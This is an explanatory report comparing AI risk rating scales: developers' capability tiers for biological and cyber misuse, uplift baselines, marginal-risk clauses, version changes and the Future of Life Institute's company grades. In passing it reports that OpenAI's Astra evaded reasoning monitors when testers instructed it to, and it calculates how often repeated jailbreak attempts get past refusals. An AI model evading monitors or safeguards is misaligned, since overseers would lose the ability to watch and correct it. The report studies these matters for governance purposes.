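# AI Risk Rating Scales: Why They Differ, Whether They Can Be Compared, and How to Design Public Ratings

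## What a risk rating measures, and how AI came to have so many

An AI risk rating places an AI model, a use of AI or an AI company at one level of an ordered scale, such as a letter grade or a numbered class. A rating scale consists of the levels and the rule for assigning them. Developers, auditors, testing firms, campaign groups and legislators have each built their own scales, most of them since 2023. The same word often means different things on different scales.

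A high rating can be a warning on one scale and praise on another. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy on severe risks, a model rated High has capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a high grade is praise for good conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the index and asks a panel of experts to grade nine companies. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol is rated High for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI itself received a C in the July 2026 edition of the index. The two ratings are compatible, and a company could rise on both scales at once by building a more dangerous model and managing it better.

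### The six parts of a rating scale

Any rating scale has six parts, and two scales can differ in each of them.

- The object rated is whatever receives the level. OpenAI's High belongs to a model, the index grade to a company.
- The property measured is what there is more or less of from one level to the next. OpenAI's levels track what a model can do in areas such as cyberattack.
- The evidence is what the rater looks at. The index reviewers read public documents and companies' survey answers, gathered up to 3 June 2026.
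- The cut points are the values or descriptions that separate one level from the next. The EU AI Act has one at 10²⁵ training operations.
- The consequence is what follows from a level. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at High.
- The last part is who rates and who pays. OpenAI rates its own models at its own expense, while the index reviewers are volunteers.

People discussing the index often mistake what it rates. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs. A buyer who picks a chatbot by its maker's grade is relying on a rating of the company rather than the chatbot.

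Developers sometimes leave unclear what property they are measuring. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often fail to specify whether they concern a model's raw capability or its capability in a particular setting. A model that automates attacks on well-defended targets for an expert may fail to do so for a novice, so a level that doesn't specify the user could describe either case. Measures of uplift, the extra help a model gives someone compared with what they could do without it, also need a baseline date. OpenAI measures uplift in biology against the tools available in 2021. A developer that used the best model already on the market as its baseline would find less uplift in the same product, and that baseline would rise as better models were released. The same paper warns that comparison with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise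 intolerable risks.

Choosing a cut point involves a trade-off between precision and relevance to harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites two cut points based on computing power: the EU's 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk, and the 10²⁶ operations that a US executive order set as its threshold for reporting. Anyone with the training records can check such a number, but computing power is a poor guide to harm. Descriptions of dangerous abilities relate more directly to harm but are harder to apply. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports the criticism that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant in OpenAI's first framework.

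A threshold is a cut point that triggers an action. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, the one above High, for its upcoming model Astra, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. An index grade triggers no such action, and the Future of Life Institute relies on reputational pressure instead. When a rating has consequences, the rater also has a motive to keep it low. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. Astra is evidence that a developer will sometimes give its own model a rating that restricts the developer's work, but it is only one case, and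 outsiders cannot see the ratings that a company considered and dropped.

### Hazard, capability and residual risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a model that can write working attack code. Severity is the size of the harm if it happens, and probability is the chance that it happens in a given period. Risk combines the two, most simply by multiplication. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk, such as making the model refuse requests or limiting who may use it. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

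Suppose that model A can plan an attack that would shut down a hospital group's computers and cost $100 million. Without safeguards, criminals who use the model have a 2% chance of success in a year, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million a year. The developer then adds safeguards that stop nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded. This lowers the probability to 0.2% and the residual risk to $200,000 a year. Model B is less capable, and criminals who use it have only a 1% chance of succeeding at the same attack in a year, but its developer releases it without safeguards. Its residual risk is therefore $1 million a year. This is five times model A's, even though model A is more capable, so capability and residual risk scales would rank the two models in opposite orders.

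Multiplying likelihood by harm also loses information. A one-in-a-million chance each year of $200 billion in damage has the same expected loss as model A's residual risk, $200,000 a year, but few people would treat the two alike. OpenAI's framework covers only the most severe harms, those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Because multiplication hides such differences in severity, a limit on risk usually states likelihood and harm separately. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

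Hardly anyone can fill in X and Y with confidence. Aviation regulators have enough data to set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but estimates for general-purpose AI remain complex and imprecise, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. Developers therefore use capability as a proxy for risk. A capability tier is set by what a model could help someone do, or do by itself, before accounting for safeguards. Residual risk is judged later and separately. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

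In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later. The rating was based on evidence that Astra could carry out an attack, since it had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a working break-in. The evidence for release was about defence, and included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for forbidden cyber help.

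A refusal rate is only one part of what determines residual risk. If an attacker made ten independent attempts with the same chance of success each time, the probability of at least one request getting through would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about three in five. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar measured rate for a related kind of attack, with sophisticated attackers succeeding around half the time when they have ten attempts. The probability of serious harm should be much lower, because one answered request does not complete an attack and OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitoring and access limits, but nobody has published that figure.

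Greater capability can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors that read this reasoning when testers instructed it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A capability tier leaves out these findings, which a rating of residual risk would have to weigh against each other.

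### Levels with an order but no distances

Most risk ratings are ordinal, meaning their levels have an order but the distances between them are undefined. Critical is worse than High on OpenAI's scale, but the scale doesn't specify whether it is twice as bad or a hundred times as bad. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, because they don't show whether the runner-up finished a second or an hour behind the winner.

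Averaging letter grades requires deciding how far apart they are. Suppose one company gets an A for security and an F for planning, and another gets a C for both. If A counts as 4, C as 2 and F as 0, both companies average 2. If F counts as −2 instead, on the view that a failure in planning is disastrous, the first company's average drops to 1. If F stays at 0 and A counts as 6, it rises to 3. All three scales keep the grades in the same order, so the letters alone cannot show which company did better, and the result depends on the numbers someone chose for them.

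The Future of Life Institute makes such a choice when it converts its reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them. In the usual form of that scale, neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except that an F is 0.7 below a D−. Those gaps are a convention of American schools and don't measure how much more dangerous one company is than another. Small differences in the results deserve little trust. In the July 2026 index, Alibaba Cloud matched Z.ai's letter in five of six domains and beat it in the sixth, yet Z.ai had the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87, probably because the overall score draws on finer numbers than the rounded domain letters. Rounding also means that a small difference in score can change the letter. OpenAI's average of 2.28 earned a C, and 2.30 would apparently have earned a C+.

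The median avoids the problem of arbitrary numbers. With seven reviewers, it is the fourth grade from the top, however the grades are numbered, as long as their order is kept. Its drawback is that one reviewer's alarm has no more weight than mild disapproval. Averaging percentages on a test can also mislead. Each task passed counts equally, but ten more points on a hacking test may not add the same danger at the bottom of the range as at the top. Ordinal levels also complicate any mapping, which is a rule that converts a level on one scale into a level on another.

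### How the schemes multiplied

The first developer scales date from 2023, when Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Such documents, which this report calls safety frameworks, describe a developer's thresholds, tests and responses to severe risk, and each company wrote its own levels.

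An international agreement then made this the general pattern. On 21 May 2024 sixteen organisations, among them Amazon, Meta, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also had to explain how it chose the thresholds, and to continue with a system whose risks reached one only if it judged that the residual risks would stay below that threshold. The commitments set no common threshold or test. A closing note permits thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. Because these are different properties, the signatories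 could all comply while using scales that cannot be compared.

The signatories gave the evolving state of the science as a reason to let approaches change, and there was a case for leaving the choice open. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* reports the view that different types of threshold should rest on different metrics. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year. Bengio and colleagues saw the variety as an obstacle to coordination, but one that might also reveal which approaches work best. Finding out which work best requires a common measure of success. The types of threshold also have no universally accepted definitions, according to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting at the French summit.

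Outside groups began grading companies as researchers complained that company policies were too vague and too hard to verify. The Future of Life Institute issued its first index, covering six companies, in late 2024, and by July 2025 SaferAI, another nonprofit, was rating companies' risk management. Testing firms and auditors added scores and certificates for particular products and procedures. New scales are still appearing. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

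Legal requirements have so far added to the number of scales. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require the frameworks that companies once wrote voluntarily, and argues for minimum thresholds that are consistent across companies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. This framework has its own risk tiers, which cover harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattack. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so the company now has two sets of levels for overlapping dangers. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety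 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The levels described here come from version 2, of 15 April 2025.

The scales in use in December 2026 belong to five main families. Legal classes are mostly hazard classes, which depend on how much harm a thing could do in its use, regardless of the particular product's quality.

| Family | Object rated | Property measured | Evidence | Cut points | Consequence of a level | Who rates and who pays |
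|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tiers | A model | What it could help someone do, or do by itself, before safeguards | The developer's tests and expert trials | Written descriptions, with few numbers | Stronger safeguards or security, or a pause | The developer, at its own expense |
| Company grades | A company | How well it manages risk and how open it is | Public documents and survey answers | Grade boundaries on an average of reviewers' marks | Publicity | An outside group, from its own funds or with volunteers |
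| Model test scores | A model, with or without its safeguards | Success on a set of tasks, or resistance to a set of attacks | Test results | Often none; users of the score choose their own | None automatically, though buyers and developers may act on it | Researchers, testing firms or the developer; whoever orders the test usually pays |
| Certificates | A product, or a company's procedures | Conformity with a written standard | Documents, interviews and sometimes tests | Usually pass or fail | The right to display the certificate | An auditor; the company under review usually pays |
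| Legal classes | A use or a model | Potential harm in use, or training compute as a stand-in | The product's purpose, or training records | Lists of uses in the law, or a number such as 10²⁵ operations | Legal duties | Lawmakers set the classes; companies often classify themselves and bear the cost |

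## Capability tiers in developers' safety frameworks

Developers use capability tiers to decide in advance which model abilities will require stronger protection. Their policies have become broadly similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' published safety frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven describe how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Nine define capability thresholds, the exceptions being Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and nine specify when testing takes place. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit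 to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments.

These counts are good evidence that the companies organise their policies in the same way, but poor evidence that they set their thresholds at the same level, because METR counted any threshold regardless of its level. The policies are also alike partly because METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and the Seoul commitments then called for every signatory to set thresholds. Lawmakers have since added to the pressure to adopt them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use.

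### The scales in force in December 2026

OpenAI rates a model separately in each of the three areas it tracks, before counting the model's safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a risk in this way if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. A model rated High needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

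A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Once OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level, it began moving work on the model into isolated environments with restricted network access. It also added monitors that read Astra's written reasoning during training and evaluation and can interrupt risky activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Because Critical is the top of the scale, OpenAI would have to give a far more capable successor the same cyber rating. For Astra, the scale also no longer has the unreached tier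 that the EU code asks for, although OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework has tiers of its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds but no longer has a single ladder of levels. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current when the page was updated on 2 December 2026. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in sensitive settings, and one concerns automated research.

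A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the upper threshold if it would let a well-funded team design and use a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

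At the lower threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining the protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security for the model weights. At the upper threshold, it extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and sends policymakers recommendations for detecting the threats early. The thresholds don't account for safeguards, but Anthropic's Risk Reports do. These reports, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months, analyse the risk that remains for each kind of threat.

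ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a name that recalls laboratory biosafety levels. In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, a level described both a model and the safeguards around it. Since October 2024 a level has described only the safeguards, so "ASL-3" now indicates only indirectly how dangerous a model is. Anthropic has also stopped defining levels for future models because it found lists of required controls too rigid. It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

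Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) defines two kinds of level. A Critical Capability Level is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody restrained it. A Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, is a lower point at which the harm could be significant but not severe. The framework does not quantify "severe" or "significant". Its weapons levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They concern the extra help a model could give people or groups with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI.

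When a model reaches either kind of level for misuse, Google DeepMind assesses the residual risk, and an internal body must find that risk acceptable before release. A Critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk far enough. For each Critical level, Google DeepMind recommends how securely to protect the weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends only a strengthened level 2 for CBRN, reasoning that the groups who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's level 4 for the whole industry at its upper weapons threshold, but that threshold concerns much better-resourced attackers, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendation alone.

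Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already uses both kinds of level. It assesses the model separately against the Critical and Tracked levels for CBRN, but only against the Critical level for cybersecurity, because Google DeepMind has not defined a Tracked level there.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, lists catastrophic outcomes and divides each into threat scenarios. It rates a model by how much the model would help someone carry out a scenario. The moderate and high levels depend on the amount of this help, or uplift. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate that risk. Because the levels depend on the model's contribution to a scenario rather than the severity of the outcome, a model could in principle be moderate for the worst outcome and critical for a milder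 one.

Two further frameworks in METR's comparison show how the scales vary. Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical. It gives a low CBRN rating to a model that "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. A knowledgeable model that refused to answer would apparently be rated low too, so a safeguard could lower what looks like a capability rating. Magic, a small developer of coding models, has a single biological threshold, which a model can reach in two ways.

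### Wordings for biological misuse

The table sets the wordings next to one another. Those of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Magic are as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Developer and version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Who receives the help | Baseline stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Critical: "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Lower: novices with basic relevant training. Upper: an expert, or nobody if the model does the work alone | Lower: tools available in 2021. Upper: none |
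| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Non-novel weapons: "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Novel weapons: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" | Lower: people with, for example, a science degree. Upper: a well-funded team | Lower: none. Upper: the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical level: "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | None | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
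| Meta (as of December 2025) | Outcome 1: "known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons for low and moderate skill actors" | Outcome 3: "high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities for high-skilled actors" | Lower: small cells. Upper: a group with extensive resources | None by date, though "uniquely enable" implies a comparison with other means |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | High: "a meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor's" ability with a known threat | Critical: "uplift to an expert's ability to develop a highly dangerous novel threat" | Lower: someone with a science education. Upper: an expert | None |
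| Magic (as of December 2025) | "a non-expert malicious actor can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" | Same threshold: "an expert can synthesize a novel biological threat" | A non-expert or an expert | None |

The lower thresholds nearly agree. Each describes someone without specialist expertise who successfully makes a weapon with the model's help, usually one of a kind that already exists. Much of the apparent disagreement is in the labels. A biology graduate is a "novice" for OpenAI and a "medium-skilled actor" for Microsoft. More seriously, what Google DeepMind calls Critical is close to what OpenAI calls High. In biology, there is little reason to think that a model that has reached Google DeepMind's Critical is more dangerous than one that has reached OpenAI's High, though a newspaper reader would naturally assume so.

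Some real differences remain at this level. Anthropic's threshold covers both making and using the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only making it. Meta includes medium-impact weapons, whereas Anthropic requires serious potential for catastrophe. The developers also don't say how reliably the help must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that OpenAI's High could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, that could mean one success or 10,000. Two companies could therefore adopt OpenAI's exact wording and still rate the same model differently.

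The upper thresholds differ in substance. OpenAI asks whether an expert could develop a dangerous new threat with the model's help. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a scarce specialist on a team that already has money and scientists. In Meta's scenario, the model need only "meaningfully accelerate" the work of a group with extensive resources, which is a lower bar than enabling something previously impossible. Google DeepMind has no upper level for CBRN, and its second level is lower than its first.

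OpenAI also has a second route to Critical that no other developer in the table shares. A model qualifies if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could run a robotic laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen on its own. Under Anthropic's wording, that model would cross only the lower weapons threshold because the pathogen isn't new, although the automation might matter for other parts of the policy. A different model might supply the missing expertise for designing a new pathogen, but only to a team of fifteen trained scientists with a large budget. That model would closely fit Anthropic's upper threshold, but whether it is Critical for OpenAI depends on whether helping a team counts as enabling "an expert". The two upper thresholds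 therefore can't be ranked by strictness, since each covers a model that the other might not.

### Capability and outcome

Developers' levels don't match partly because some developers define a level by what the model can do and others by what would happen as a result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* classifies OpenAI's cyber levels as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

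Suppose criminals attempt some attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $20 million a year. If criminals made only 50 attempts a year, the same model would add $1 million. Its level on a capability-based scale would be the same in both cases, because its abilities are the same. Its level on an outcome-based scale could differ, depending on how much added harm the developer regards as severe. The outcome-based level could also fall with no change to the model, for instance if hospitals and banks improved their defences.

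An outcome-based threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but to apply it, the developer must estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how well their targets will defend themselves. Outsiders can do little to check those estimates. A capability-based threshold is easier to test in a laboratory, but the result doesn't show how much harm to expect.

In practice the two types overlap. Google DeepMind describes its levels as outcomes but tests for the abilities it thinks would produce them, using what it calls early warning evaluations. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below each Critical level to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. An outside tester could probably reproduce much of this work, but would find it harder to reproduce the judgement that a given set of abilities adds harm "at severe scale".

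### The baseline for measuring help

Developers measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for its High threshold in biology, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. These two are probably close in effect, since the language models of 2021 were far weaker than today's. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic measures uplift against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The public could already use ChatGPT and GPT-4 by then, so any help those models gave does not count towards the threshold.

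Suppose that a team trying to build a certain weapon would have a 2% chance of success with no AI, 5% with the best model of 2023, and 8% with a new model. The new model adds six percentage points over Google DeepMind's baseline, which is no AI, but only three over Anthropic's, which is the best model of 2023. Nobody outside the companies can say whether three points would be enough to reach a tier, because neither company publishes a figure. But a reported uplift is hard to interpret unless the tester also names the baseline.

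Baselines differ within companies too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows that OpenAI specifies a baseline for its High level in biology but none for its cyber levels. Anthropic states one for novel weapons but not for non-novel ones.

Because the baseline is fixed at the tools of 2021, each generation of models moves further from it. Once a leading model has reached High in biology, its more capable successors will almost certainly reach it too. The scale is then saturated, meaning that most products score near the top. The High level can still trigger safeguards, but it no longer helps readers compare new models.

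Developers measure automated AI research against the trend in AI progress. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the change. Doubling the speed means achieving two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one.

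To cross the threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, research progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has observed without such help. If AI tools sped up research while, for example, a chip shortage slowed it down, overall progress might look steady. This would not cross the threshold, even if progress were twice as fast as it would have been without the tools. For weapons, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare only with a world that lacks the newer tools, so a reader who applied the idea of uplift from biology to this case would wrongly conclude that the threshold had been crossed.

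Google DeepMind likewise compares progress with historical rates for its acceleration level. It defines the level by whether a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", so the rating depends on events at the company as well as on the model's abilities. Google reported that it had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research with Gemini 4 Argon, but the same model might have had a different effect at another company. Google's separate automation level requires that a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost.

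### Clauses about rivals

A developer can also consider marginal risk, which is the risk its model would add to that already posed by competitors' released models. Google DeepMind does this when deciding whether residual risk is acceptable. It reasons that its own release is less likely to add much danger if another company has released a model at the same level with weaker safeguards. It may also lower its recommended security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that OpenAI also uses marginal risk to take other developers' behaviour into account.

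Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do itself and a list of what it recommends to the whole industry. Some unconditional commitments remain. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists among them the promise to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach the weapons thresholds.

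Anthropic argues that a careful company that paused alone could leave the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force for abilities that models on the market already have. If anyone can use an unguarded model for a dangerous task, withholding an equally capable guarded one prevents little harm. The argument is weaker for new abilities, because a pause would delay when anyone first gets them, unless a rival is about to reach them too. Companies have an obvious interest in believing that a rival is that close.

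Marginal risks can also add up. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year without AI, and ten developers in turn release models that each raise it by 0.2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the chance has tripled to 3%. An assessment against a fixed baseline would show the whole increase.

Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the marginal risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. Under two other commitments, competitors' positions can require Anthropic to be more cautious. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence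 that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will make a similarly strong case or delay. Both commitments require good information about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

These clauses weaken the link between a capability level and the precautions it triggers. Two models could reach the same level a year apart, and the later one could have lighter safeguards because a rival had released a similar model in the meantime. So even if two companies' levels match, the companies may not take the same precautions.

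### Changes between versions

Developers often revise their scales. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and some of the revisions changed what a level means. Version 2.2 described worrying cyber abilities, including discovering new ways to exploit unknown flaws, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but version 3.4 sets no threshold at which the results require more safeguards. If Anthropic built a model with Astra's abilities, the model would have no cyber level, which is different from having a low one.

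The weapons thresholds changed as well. In version 2.2, the lower threshold covered radiological and nuclear weapons and didn't require potential for catastrophic damage. The current wording omits those weapons and adds that requirement. The upper threshold concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs" and now concerns help to a well-funded team. Anthropic revised the upper threshold again in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it was worried about. The statement that a model "has not reached Anthropic's upper biological threshold" therefore means something different for a 2025 model than for a late 2026 model.

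The research threshold shows why outsiders may be suspicious of such changes. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had a threshold for models able to automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later, and the version now in force has no threshold for entry-level work, only a much higher one for replacing the entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The sabotage threshold covers part of the gap, since Anthropic's main requirement at the old research threshold was a case that misaligned models would not cause harm. Anthropic may have removed the old threshold because it had proved impossible to apply or because its models were about to cross it, and it is hard to tell from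 outside which consideration weighed more.

Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for each next safety level in advance when it issued version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in March 2025, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be far ahead in chemistry but ordinary in automated research. A single level for the whole model would hide this difference, which is presumably why the other developers rate each area separately.

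OpenAI's trial scale of December 2023 had low, medium, high and critical levels. In version 2, released in April 2025, the company stopped distinguishing between low and medium, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI had already rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. Under version 2, a reader can infer that those models fell below the old high level, but can't distinguish them from a model rated low.

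Google DeepMind has added a Tracked level to its scale, which is milder than Critical. For CBRN, the new level covers models that would previously have had no level, making the scheme stricter at the low end. For misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend, the label has become milder. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, placed misalignment among the Critical levels on an exploratory basis. Version 3.1 applies the Tracked label to stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out the setting in which it is running, but Google DeepMind also introduced a definite process for deciding whether the risk at that level is acceptable.

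The next change will probably come from OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, the company said the growing risks had been underlined by the incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and by the first evidence that Astra might be Critical. If the new version redefines the levels, Astra's Critical rating will belong to a retired scale, as o1-preview's medium rating already does.

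## Grades for how companies manage risk

Company grades are based on policies and conduct rather than what a model can do, so a company can earn the best grade in its industry while building one of the most dangerous models. In the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first and the French developer Mistral came last. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to that edition describes Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks. Mistral's models have no such record. Anthropic led because of its relatively open publishing, detailed safety framework, research and governance.

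GovAI published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* in 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks and another 13 companies had signalled that they would follow. The rubric's seven criteria include the framework's credibility and how likely the company is to comply with it. Graders give the framework one of six grades on each criterion, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). GovAI suggested applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, read one another's reasons and then grade again. One of the two main schemes in use in 2026 relies on expert judgement, and the other uses a long checklist.

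### The AI Safety Index

The index has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider | Range of grades, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ to F |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use | B− to F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | B− to F |
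| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling far more capable systems | D+ to F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B to F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reporting, stance on regulation | B+ to D− |

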